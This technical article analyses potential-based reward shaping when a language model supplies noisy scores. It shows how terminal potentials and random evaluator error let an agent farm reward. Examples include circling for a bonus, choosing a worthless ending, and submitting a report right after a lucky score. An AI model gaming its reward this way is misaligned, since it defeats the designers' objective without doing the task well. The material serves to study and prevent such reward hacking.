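# Keeping lucky evaluator scores when an episode ends: noisy potentials, termination and truncation in reward shaping

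## Potentials, shaping rewards and noisy scores from a language model

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer gives every situation a number, called its potential, that estimates how promising it is, and the program receives a small extra reward for moving to a more promising one. Done correctly, this can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. The original proof assumes that the potential is a fixed function and, in its usual form, that the task never ends. Neither assumption holds when a language model supplies the scores, with some error in each, and the program decides when it has finished. The program may then be able to stop just after a lucky score and keep the extra reward.

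### Reinforcement learning in brief

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward as the environment moves to the next state. A state must include everything that affects what happens next. For a robot arm, that might be the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects on the table. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

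An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to wherever it stops. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in the episode, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + ⋯, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward delayed by a hundred steps counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

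The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. These values are not given in advance, so many algorithms train an estimate of them, called the critic, alongside the policy.

### Why designers add reward, and how agents farm it

The simplest reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 for everything else. It is easy to specify correctly but often hard to learn from, because every failed attempt gets the same reward. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms on such a reward. In runs where the arm reached the goal by chance, it soon learned the task. In many other runs the arm never reached the goal by chance, and the return stayed at zero throughout training.

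The obvious remedy is a bonus for getting closer to the goal, but an agent can exploit it. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, receiving the bonus on each lap.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper of that name, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1. If each step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, an ordinary step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so a round trip between two neighbouring positions gives 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more total reward than one that goes to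 the goal.

### The theorem of 1999

The repair is to charge for going back exactly what the agent earned for coming. Give each state s a potential Φ(s), and for a move from s to s' pay the shaping reward

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

In Klassen's row, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3. These cancel, so a round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

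Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding a shaping reward of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever function Φ is. Conversely, they proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it by a positive constant, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

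One can see why by adding up the shaping rewards over an endless run:

Σ γᵏ (γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)) = −Φ(s₀), summing over k = 0, 1, 2, …

For each state after the first, shaping adds γᵏΦ(sₖ) when the agent arrives and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. These terms cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which no action can alter, and the discounted potential of the latest state, which has not yet been subtracted. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states that this last term shrinks to zero as the run continues if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Shaping then shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount. A task that ends after finitely many steps needs a further condition on the last term, and Bahrpeyma credits that condition to later work, not to the 1999 theorem.

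Under any policy, the shaped Q(s, a) equals the original Q(s, a) minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, shaping does not change the ranking of actions in each state. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal, which matters because learners rarely find the exact optimum.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the total reward over an episode, not how quickly an agent learns. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) makes this point about PPO, a widely used training algorithm that works from the rewards of single steps and short sums of them. A poor potential can push such a learner in the wrong direction for a long time, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

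Klassen suggests the optimal value function V* as a good potential. With Φ = V*, every state's optimal value under the shaped reward is zero, and the expected shaped reward of a single step is enough to tell a good action from a bad one. We don't know V* in advance, but we can ask a language model for a rough guess at how well things will go from the current state.

### How a model supplies the potential

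The most direct way to get a potential from a language model is to prompt for it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a similar prompt for a crafting task based on the game Minecraft. The model receives the instruction, the states and actions so far and the current state, and estimates the expected future reward as a number between 0.0 and 1.0. The paper uses this number as a value estimate and not for shaping, but a designer could ask for Φ in almost the same words. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) prompts models that also take images, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to rate task completion from 0 to 100 at every observation. Its prompt allows the score to fall when something the robot achieved is undone, as a potential should.

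Other designs do not call the language model during training. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes a progress function for each subtask, and the combined functions serve as Φ. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses a trained reward model for robotic manipulation as Φ and supports this choice with an invariance proof that, like the sum above, uses an infinite horizon.

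Müller and Kudenko learn the potential from comparisons. They show a small vision-language model two images from the agent's own experience along with a description of the goal, and ask which image is closer to it. From many such answers they train a network r(s) so that the gap between two images' ratings predicts which one the model will prefer. The potential is then

Φ(s) = 0.9 · σ(r(s)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and Φ is set to zero at terminal states. The factor 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so that arriving there still pays. As training goes on they collect more comparisons, retrain the network and recompute the stored shaping rewards.

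The comparisons are not very accurate. Across seven tasks, the models picked the right image between 47.7% and 75.3% of the time, while always picking the same side would have scored 49.5%. Müller and Kudenko argue that this is tolerable because, by the theorem, a wrong potential slows learning but does not change the optimal policy. They tested this on a door-opening task by replacing the model with an artificial labeller whose accuracy they could set. Even when every label was wrong, the agents learned to optimise the original reward.

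### Predictable and random error

Call one score returned by the evaluator for one state a draw. It is useful to split a draw into three parts:

draw = Φ(s) + b(s) + ε.

From here on, Φ(s) is the true potential, the score a perfect evaluator would give. The predictable error b(s) recurs whenever the evaluator scores the same state or kind of state. The random error ε changes from call to call and averages to zero over many calls.

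Müller and Kudenko found a clear example of predictable error. They presented each pair of images in both orders, so an unbiased model would have chosen the second image about half the time. On all four tasks in one of their environments, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of its answers. Error can also depend on which model is the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model against five language-model judges and found that the choice of judge alone changed the results substantially.

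The split matters because the theorem applies differently to the two errors. The predictable error is a function of the state, so Φ(s) + b(s) is itself a potential, though a worse one, and the theorem covers it as it stands. In this sense, Müller and Kudenko can tolerate bad labels. The random error is not a function of the state. Whether it cancels depends on details the theorem does not address, starting with whether the score subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same draw that was added when it arrived.

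The kind of error depends on how the designer uses the evaluator. A program written by a language model returns the same number each time it scores the same state, so its errors are predictable. The same is true of Müller and Kudenko's network between updates, because any randomness in the individual labels is already fixed in its weights. Only a model that generates new scores for states during training produces random error in the strict sense.

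### How much the scores vary

To measure random error, score the same thing several times. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a technical report on models for legal and other professional work, define judge noise in just this way. For each of N outputs to each of P prompts they call the judge J times with identical settings, take the variance of the J scores, and average over all the outputs:

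σ²(judge) = (1/PN) Σ s², with s² = (1/(J − 1)) Σ (r − r̄)²,

where r is a single score and r̄ the mean score for that output. They then compare the noise with the variance of the expected scores between outputs to the same prompt. If the second is no larger than the first, at least half of the spread the learner sees is chance. Training scores each output once, so the noise goes into the reward at full strength. Such checks are becoming routine: *AgentOmnia* (2026) scores reward models on repeatability, among other things, and sets a minimum that each has to reach.

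Some language-model judges give nearly the same score each time they assess the same work. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a model check solutions to mathematics problems against a short list of yes-or-no criteria. They scored 10 solutions 10 times each, and the repeated verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983. If that rate is the share of pairs of verdicts that agree, the random error on a single criterion has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The average of six or seven such criteria, about the number in their lists, would then have a standard deviation below 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, provided the errors on different criteria are independent. Ten solutions is a small sample, but *Loupe* (2026), on agents that generate video, reports similar consistency in a larger one. Its judge scored every step of 1,000 trajectories three times, and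 for 93.6% of the steps the highest and lowest scores were within 0.1 of each other. If the errors were normal and equally large everywhere, their standard deviation would be about 0.03. More likely, the scores hardly vary on most steps and vary a lot on a few.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found much less consistent judges. It ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench, a benchmark where the judge picks the better of two chatbot conversations or calls a tie. It measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance; 0.8 is usually considered good. The judges scored 0.265, 0.507 and 0.563, and even the best gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. On a simpler task, deciding whether a summary was faithful to its article, alpha rose to between 0.33 and 0.79. *Reference-Free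 Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings for each response and found that even the best judges gave a rating other than their most common one about a quarter of the time.

These figures are not directly comparable because alpha, unlike a raw agreement rate, corrects for chance agreement. The models in the 2025 work are also older. Still, I don't think these differences explain the whole gap.

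The amount of noise also depends on the question. Chen and colleagues prefer narrow criteria because an overall judgement makes the model weigh several qualities at once, and it weighs them differently from one call to the next. Asking for a single number for overall progress is therefore likely to produce noisier scores.

A judge can also give consistent scores that are inaccurate. In Xie and colleagues' study, the judge's verdicts differed from those of human annotators on 10.7% of criteria, about six times as often as its repeated verdicts differed from each other, though annotators' mistakes will account for some of that gap. For the same reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports agreement between repeated scores separately from agreement with people. Switching off the randomness in the model's output doesn't help much either. When Haldar and Hockenmaier did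 so on the summary task, accuracy was slightly below the average of single random runs, and a majority vote over three runs was more accurate than both. The error that remains with the randomness off is predictable, so an agent that meets similar states often enough can learn it.

### An agent that revises a report

Suppose an agent is writing a report. The state is the current version together with the instructions. At each step the agent either revises the report or submits it. After every revision, a language model scores the new version from 0 to 1, and the shaping reward is computed from these scores. Submitting ends the episode at the version last scored and gives the agent the task reward, which depends on the report's actual quality. The agent gets no further shaping reward unless the designer adds one.

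Letting the policy decide when to stop is realistic. In the training environments of Chen and colleagues, the task ends when the agent takes a turn without calling a tool. However, they reward only the finished run as a whole, not progress along the way.

In this example, γ = 0.99 and the evaluator's random error has a standard deviation of 0.05, a little more than the steadier judges' scores imply. The current version of the report has a true potential of 0.50, and the evaluator scores it correctly. The agent's revision has a true potential of 0.60. The evaluator tends to overrate reports that open with a neat summary, which adds 0.03, and random error adds another 0.05, so the revision scores 0.68. The shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.68 − 0.50, or about 0.173, where the true potentials would have given 0.094. If the agent revises again and the same score is still used, the next shaping reward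 subtracts the full 0.68, which removes the excess. If the agent submits instead, no later reward subtracts the score, so the excess remains.

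## The potential term that remains when an episode stops

In the report-writing example, the agent kept an evaluator's error by submitting. An agent that stops also keeps the rest of the final score, even if the evaluator never makes an error. To isolate this effect, assume for now that Φ is a fixed, deterministic function of the state. An episode starts in s_0, takes T steps and stops in s_T.

The shaping reward for the step from s_t to s_(t+1) has weight γ^t in the return. For an episode of three steps, the weighted rewards are:

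- first step: γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)
- second step: γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)
- third step: γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2)

The middle terms cancel as they do in an endless run, but no fourth step follows to subtract γ³Φ(s_3). The general case works the same way:

Σ γ^t (γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)), summing over t = 0, …, T − 1

= [γΦ(s_1) + ⋯ + γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)) + γ^T Φ(s_T)] − [Φ(s_0) + γΦ(s_1) + ⋯ + γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))]

= γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

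Grześ (2017) derived this result in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* and explained what it implies for the theorem. This is the later work that Bahrpeyma credits with the extra condition for tasks that end.

As in the endless case, subtracting Φ(s_0) shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. If the starting state is random, the average shift is the same for every policy.

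The final potential term, γ^T Φ(s_T), depends on the agent's actions because they determine where and when the episode stops. The agent can gain by steering towards an ending with a high potential. It can also gain by changing when the episode ends. Suppose every possible ending has the same potential C, and γ is below 1. If C is positive, γ^T C is larger for shorter episodes, so the agent gains by finishing early. If C is negative, it gains by delaying the end. This timing effect disappears only when C is zero or γ is 1.

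### A worse ending that wins

Grześ gives a small example. From some state with potential 0, the agent can move to either of two terminal states. One gives a task reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000. The other gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent should obviously choose the 100. With shaping, though, the first move pays 1000γ and the second pays 100 + 10γ, so the worthless ending wins whenever

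1000γ > 100 + 10γ, that is, γ > 10/99 ≈ 0.101.

Practical discount factors are nearly always far above this. At γ = 0.99 the agent compares 990 with 109.9.

In his 2010 doctoral thesis, Grześ proposed setting the shaping reward for the last move to zero. He withdraws this fix in the 2017 paper because it only moves the problem back one step. Without the last shaping reward, the sum stops at γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)) − Φ(s_0), so the agent keeps the potential of the state before the last. For example, suppose there is one extra state before each ending, with potential 1000 on the way to the worthless ending and 10 on the way to the good one. The last move on each route gives no shaping reward, but the bad route is still worth 1000γ and the good one 10γ + 100γ. The bad route is therefore worth more for every γ above zero, which is a worse result than without the fix.

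Setting the last potential to zero works because the shaping reward for the last move becomes 0 − Φ(s_(T−1)), which subtracts the potential left from earlier moves. Müller and Kudenko describe this as the only requirement that finite episodes place on the potential. The rule also has side effects.

The potentials in Grześ's example are terrible guesses, but the same problem occurs with an accurate evaluator. Suppose the agent that revises a report has γ = 1 and a score that always equals the report's true quality. The task reward is the quality of the submitted version, minus 0.03 for each revision. One more revision would raise the quality by 0.02, which is less than the 0.03 penalty, so the agent should submit. But the revision would also raise the final potential term by 0.02, so the shaped return would rise by 0.01. The agent keeps revising after it should have stopped because it is rewarded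 twice for the same improvement.

With several agents, the leftover term can create a new equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Grześ gives the example of a two-step game for two agents with final rewards of 10, −10 and 9. Without shaping, the outcome worth −10 is not an equilibrium. It becomes an equilibrium if its potential M is large enough and every other state has potential 0. Without discounting, any M above 20 is large enough, because M − 10 then exceeds the best alternative of 10.

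Designers can also use the leftover term to guide exploration. R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, assumes that a state-action pair leads to an imaginary state of very high value until it has tried that pair often enough. Its planned paths stop where the known part of the model ends. Grześ shows that if the potential were zero at all these stopping points, shaping would have no effect on exploration. He therefore allows positive potentials there, and the leftover term then makes the agent try the more promising unfamiliar states first.

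### Where the 1999 theorem subtracts the last potential

Grześ's example does not contradict the theorem of 1999, which in its usual form describes a task that never ends. A task with an ending can be put into that form by making the terminal state absorbing: once the agent enters, it stays there forever and receives no more task reward. The shaping reward does not stop, however. Each further step goes from s_T to s_T and pays

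γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T) = (γ − 1)Φ(s_T).

For a positive potential this is a small charge. The charges start at step T and go on without end, so their discounted total is

γ^T (γ − 1)Φ(s_T) · (1 + γ + γ² + ⋯) = γ^T (γ − 1)Φ(s_T) / (1 − γ) = −γ^T Φ(s_T).

This is exactly the amount that the finite sum leaves unsubtracted. In Grześ's example with γ = 0.99, the agent gains 990 on entering the worthless ending and then loses 10 on every later step. Discounted back to the moment of entry, those losses also total 990, but it takes 69 steps to offset half of the gain.

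A simulator that stops on reaching s_T never subtracts any of this. Simulating the absorbing state would fix this only if the run continued for hundreds of steps.

The charge of (γ − 1)Φ is not peculiar to endings. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* splits every shaping reward into two parts:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s').

The bracketed part measures progress, and the second part depends only on the state the agent reaches. An agent in an absorbing state makes no progress, so only the second part remains. The potentials in that paper are negative, starting at −1, which reverses the sign of the second part, so an agent that turns on the spot at the start earns 0.01 per step.

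The same discrepancy appears in the learning algorithm. Under the theorem, the shaped value of a state is its original value minus its potential. An absorbing state has an original value of zero, so its shaped value should be −Φ(s_T). But learning algorithms set the value of a terminal state to zero because the agent takes no more actions there. Zero is correct for the task reward, but for the shaped reward it is off by Φ(s_T), unless Φ(s_T) is zero.

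*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same requirement from a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora, who showed that, for some simple learners, adding the shaping reward is equivalent to starting the value estimates at Φ instead of zero. Values at terminal states must be zero, so Φ must be zero there too.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the shaping reward in the absorbing state, (γ − 1)Φ(s_T), is zero, so the final potential is never cancelled however long the simulation runs. The 1999 theorem therefore needs extra assumptions, which Klassen's lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* sets out. There must be a single absorbing state, every policy must reach it with probability 1, and no reward can follow. Every run then ends with the same potential, and adding the same constant to every return does not change how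 policies rank. One of the paper's corollaries also sets this potential to zero, so that shaped and original values differ by exactly Φ(s).

Grześ writes that the 1999 paper did not consider the potential of goal states. This is slightly too strong given that corollary, though the corollary covers only undiscounted problems with one absorbing state. Grześ treats the undiscounted case with several goals. Apart from a constant, the expected total of the shaping rewards is the average of the goals' potentials, weighted by the agent's probability of ending at each goal. A policy can raise this average by favouring goals with high potentials, so the shaping is harmless only if every goal has the same potential.

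A task with many endings can still satisfy the 1999 assumptions if every ending leads to one common final state with zero potential and the agent receives the shaping reward for that last move. With or without discounting, that reward is −Φ(s_T), which cancels the entire remaining potential term in one step.

Some versions of the theorem include this final term in their conditions. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, states the result for tasks with a fixed number of steps and with costs in place of rewards. Its conditions add Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t) to the cost of every ordinary step and −Φ(s_T) to the cost at the end. The proof works backwards and needs the condition on the end cost for its first step, where the new value is the old one minus Φ(s_T). It then shows that the same relation holds at each earlier step. The notes credit Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975, well before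 reinforcement learning researchers took up the subject.

### How large the remaining term is

The final potential term is Φ(s_T) multiplied by γ^T. This factor depends heavily on the discount factor:

| γ | T = 2 | T = 10 | T = 50 | T = 324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

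The column for 324 steps matches the time limit in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, which sets Φ to zero at true endings but keeps it at the time limit. With γ = 0.99, the paper shows that keeping Φ there can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 2 × 0.04 times the largest potential. This is a small distortion for a long episode that stops on a timer.

A small γ^T is less reassuring when the agent chooses how the episode ends, because discounting shrinks the task reward on the last step by nearly the same factor. An agent about to stop compares endings by their task reward plus γΦ(s_T), and this comparison doesn't depend on how long the episode has lasted. In Grześ's example, the worthless ending scores higher by the same ratio at step 324 as at step 1.

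With γ = 1, the term keeps its full size however long the episode lasts, and

shaped return = task reward + Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0),

where the task reward is the total over the episode. All the scores in between have dropped out. Since Φ(s_0) is the same for every policy, the designer who meant to give hints along the way has in effect trained the agent on the task reward plus the evaluator's final score.

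The remaining potential can change which policy is better even when the score can never exceed the reward for success. Suppose success pays 1, failure pays 0 and scores run from 0 to 1. One policy always fails but ends in a state that scores 0.9. Another succeeds half the time and ends with an average score of 0.3. Before subtracting Φ(s_0) from both, the expected shaped return is 0.9 for the first policy and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 for the second, so shaping favors the policy that always fails.

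*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that researchers often ignore discounting when training language models because the usual reward comes only at the end of the text. That reason no longer applies when shaping adds earlier rewards, but a designer who adds shaping to an existing system may well leave γ at 1. No later reward would cancel the score either. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard setup, in which the model's end-of-text action leads to an absorbing state with zero reward from then on. This convention is right for a reward that only checks the answer.

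Designers sometimes keep the final score on purpose. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains one language model to search for evidence and another to write an answer from it. After each search turn, the answering model writes an answer from the evidence so far, and the searching model receives the change in the answer's score as a reward. Over a whole search, these changes add up to the last score minus the first. The score is the search reward itself, measured early, so maximising the total maximises what the designers wanted. The leftover term distorts the objective when a separate reward defines the task and the score is only meant as a hint.

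Mixing the two conventions causes a different error. If the designer computes the shaping reward with γ = 0.99 but adds up the rewards without discounting, the intermediate potentials no longer cancel, and each state the agent enters adds (0.99 − 1)Φ(s) to the total. A report with a potential of 0.6 would lower the agent's total by 0.006 for every step it stays at that level. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* calculates the effect for its navigation agent, whose potentials are negative. An agent that stays as far from the goal as it started collects 3.24 over 324 steps, while a successful run of 20 steps collects about 0.1.

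In three of that paper's ten runs on one task with a narrow field of view, the agent never learned. Without discounting, these agents earned between 2.51 and 2.77 in episodes that ran out of time, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal. But training used discounting, and shifting the potential so that the per-step amount became a penalty did not fix the problem, so the per-step amount does not fully explain the failures.

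### An invariance proof for language-model scores

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) apply the 1999 theorem directly to a language model's scores. The model splits a task into subgoals and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this rating multiplied by a positive constant c. They state that a policy that is optimal with shaping is also optimal without it for any bounded potential, however wrong the scores.

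Their proof uses an infinite horizon, over which the last potential correctly vanishes. Their algorithm, however, loops only until the episode terminates, and it adds the usual shaping reward, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), on the last step. It doesn't set the last potential to zero or continue to subtract shaping rewards to cancel it after termination, so its return differs from the one in the proof.

The paper's numerical check shows the difference. The example has three states, s_0, s_1 and the terminal state s_2, with γ = 0.9. Moving forward takes the agent from s_0 to s_1 and from s_1 to s_2, and the second move gives a reward of 1. The other action, "stay", gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to s_0. The best policy goes forward twice, for a discounted return of 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 from s_0.

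When Hounwanou and colleagues set Φ = 1 in every state, they report a shaped value of 0.71. The formula for finite episodes gives the same number:

0.90 + 0.9² × 1 − 1 = 0.90 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.71.

The calculation therefore kept the terminal potential. If later shaping rewards had cancelled it, either in one step or over an endless stay in s_2, the value would have been −0.10. The paper describes the shift as −Φ(s_0) plus a vanishing tail, but in a two-step episode that tail is still 81% of the terminal potential.

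The best policy nevertheless stayed the same under all four potentials in the check, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward. This result is due more to the example than to the theorem, because the example has only one ending. The leftover term therefore cannot make the agent choose a wrong ending. It can only make finishing more or less attractive than never finishing.

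There are two ways never to finish. An agent that always stays in s_0 pays 0.1 at every step, for a total of −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1. An agent that goes forward to s_1 and then uses "stay" to return pays 0.1 on every second step, which is worth

−0.09 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ −0.47.

That is the better of the two. These policies have no final potential term, because the discounted potential of the latest state really does shrink to zero. All policies subtract the same Φ(s_0), so never finishing becomes optimal when

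0.90 + 0.81 Φ(s_2) < −0.47, that is, when Φ(s_2) is below about −1.70.

A terminal potential of −2 is enough to change the best policy. Finishing is then worth 0.90 − 1.62 = −0.72 before subtracting Φ(s_0), so an agent that should finish in two steps does better by going back and forth forever. The proposition covers this potential because it is bounded, but the conclusion is false in an episode that stops at s_2. None of the four potentials in the check can have had a terminal value this low, or the best policy would have changed. The shaped value of −5.05 for the largest one would fit, for example, a potential of 10 at the start and 5 at the end. A positive terminal potential like that only makes finishing more valuable, and finishing was already the best choice.

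The ratings in this design run from 0 to 1 and c is positive, so the language model cannot produce a potential of −2. The scorer is therefore safe in the example as Hounwanou and colleagues define it, but this depends on finishing being the right choice. If the last move gave a reward of −1 instead of 1, finishing would be worth −0.90 and going back and forth −0.47, so the agent should never finish. With c = 1, a final score above about 0.53 would make the agent prefer to finish, since 0.81 × 0.53 covers the difference of 0.43. A score of 1 everywhere, the paper's own test setting, is more than enough.

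*HarnessMDP* (2026) avoids the gap by defining its shaping reward so that the potential at the last step must be zero. It trains a policy that controls the software around a language-model agent, over a fixed number of steps and without discounting. The shaped objective then equals the task objective minus the average starting potential, with no final potential term left over. The experiments set the potential to zero everywhere, so they do not test shaping.

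The subgoals in Hounwanou and colleagues' design add a second leftover term in the middle of an episode. On each step, the algorithm scores both the old and the new state against the current subgoal. If the agent completes that subgoal, the next step scores the same state against the next subgoal. The step that completed "pick up the key" may have added a potential of 1c, while the following step subtracts only 0.1c because the agent has barely begun on "unlock the door". Ignoring the discount, the agent keeps 0.9c. In effect, each change of subgoal ends an episode for the old potential. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal as soon as the agent arrives would make the terms cancel again.

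The agent currently earns extra reward for each subgoal it completes, whether or not the task requires that subgoal. Many of the subgoals in the plans may be unnecessary. On 20 small navigation tasks, the language model wrote an average of eight subgoals per plan, more than five of which matched nothing in the hand-written solutions. Hounwanou and colleagues could not have seen either leftover term in their training runs, because they set c to zero and none of their agents ever advanced to a second subgoal. They set c to zero because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware.

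## How noise enters, and when stopping on a high score pays

The sums so far used a fixed Φ, but a language model that generates its scores returns random draws. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common reward of this type. A judge model decides whether a text meets a criterion by sampling the answer True or False, and True earns a weight w. If True has probability 0.7, the same text earns w on about seven calls in ten and nothing on the rest, with a standard deviation of about 0.46w.

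Suppose the random errors of different calls are independent, with mean zero in every state and the same variance σ². For now, we treat any predictable error as part of Φ.

### One draw per state, or two

The program can call the evaluator once for each intermediate state and use the same score on arrival and on leaving (a shared draw), or it can call the evaluator again for the score it subtracts on leaving (fresh draws).

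With shared draws, each Φ(s_t) in the episode's sum becomes Φ(s_t) + ε_t. The intermediate errors cancel along with the intermediate potentials, and the discounted total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) + γ^T ε_T − ε_0.

The first error, ε_0, arises before the agent acts, so no policy can change it. The last error stays in the return along with the last potential.

With fresh draws, each intermediate state has an arrival error ε_t and a separate leaving error δ_t. The total is then

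γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) + γ^T ε_T − δ_0 + Σ γ^t (ε_t − δ_t), summing over t = 1, …, T − 1.

Every state along the way now leaves the difference of two errors in the return. If the agent's decisions do not depend on the errors, the variances of the two totals are

- shared draws: σ²(1 + γ^(2T))
- fresh draws: σ²(1 + γ^(2T) + 2 Σ γ^(2t)), summing over the same intermediate steps.

Without discounting, these variances are 2σ² for shared draws and 2Tσ² for fresh ones, so fresh draws multiply the variance by the episode length T. With σ = 0.05 and 50 steps, the noise in the return has a standard deviation of 0.07 for shared draws and 0.5 for fresh ones. Discounting at γ = 0.99 lowers the fresh-draw figure only to about 0.4. On a scale from 0 to 1, that much noise is enough to hide the difference between a good report and a poor one. Fresh draws also need nearly twice as many evaluator calls.

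A single step is equally noisy under both schemes. With a shared draw, however, a lucky score on arrival lowers the next reward by the same amount, so the luck cancels over the two steps.

*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) avoids this noise in another way. It trains a function to score states from a language model's rankings, and rewards the agent with the difference between successive scores. Where the model cannot rank two states reliably, their learned scores end up close together and the reward is near zero. This works because the function stays fixed between updates. If a model generated a new score at each visit, the scores of two equally good states would still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of σ√2.

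Designers may not notice whether they are using shared or fresh draws. In *ExpRL* (2026), a judge scores successive parts of a reasoning trace, and the paper tests several ways to turn the scores into training signals. One takes the gain from each score to the next, so each intermediate score is used in two neighbouring differences, as a shared draw is. Müller and Kudenko compute one potential for each state as the agent reaches it. Hounwanou and colleagues' algorithm instead scores both the old and the new state at every step. These scores are fresh draws if the model samples its answers and the program does not store them.

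*AgentTune* (2026), a system for training agents that use tools, caches each judge score by task, trajectory and criteria, so a repeated request can return the stored score. It also picks the judge's prompt at random on each new call, so that a policy cannot adapt to one fixed wording. Together, these features would give an unchanged text the same score every time, but an edited text would get a new score from a randomly chosen prompt. The judge is meant mainly for evaluation, because calling it on every training run is slow.

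Theory gives some support to shared draws. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko for potentials that change during learning. It requires the shaping reward to use the new state's potential when the agent arrives, and the next step to subtract that same value. A shared draw meets this condition because it acts as a potential that changes at random but stays fixed while the agent is in the state. But in episodes that end, the theorem also requires a final potential that does not depend on the agent's last action, and an agent that submits because its score is high breaks that condition.

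Bahrpeyma also warns about programs that later recompute one of the two values and leave the other unchanged, because the terms then no longer cancel. Fresh draws create the same mismatch at every intermediate state. Their mismatch averages zero, whereas a revised potential may be deliberately higher or lower.

### Quitting while ahead

Random error averages zero, so an agent can profit from it only by acting differently after lucky and unlucky draws. Whether that helps depends on how the designer draws the scores and on what the agent knows when it decides to stop:

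| Draws | What the agent knows when it decides | Average gain from random error |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | The current state's score | Positive |
| Shared | Nothing about the last state's score | None |
| Fresh | The arrival score only | None |
| Fresh | The leaving score as well | Positive |

In the report example, 0.05 of the revision's score was random error. Under shared draws, the agent can expect to keep that 0.05 if it submits and lose it if it revises again. An unlucky score gives the agent a reason to revise, because another revision cancels the bad luck. An agent that submits after lucky scores and revises after unlucky ones raises its average return without writing a better report.

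With fresh draws, the agent keeps the lucky 0.05 it has already received, because the next charge uses a new score. That score averages 0.63, which is the true 0.60 plus the evaluator's usual 0.03 for a neat opening. Submitting saves the agent nothing, since the charge for leaving will be fair on average.

The optional stopping theorem makes this argument general. A martingale is a running total whose expected next change is always zero, given everything that has happened so far, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. If there is a fixed limit on the number of rounds, no rule for quitting that uses only past events changes the gambler's average winnings. Under fresh draws the accumulated error is such a total, because step t adds

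γ^t (γε_(t+1) − δ_t),

and both errors average zero when the agent chooses its action. Choosing which states to visit does not help either, as long as the random error averages zero in all of them.

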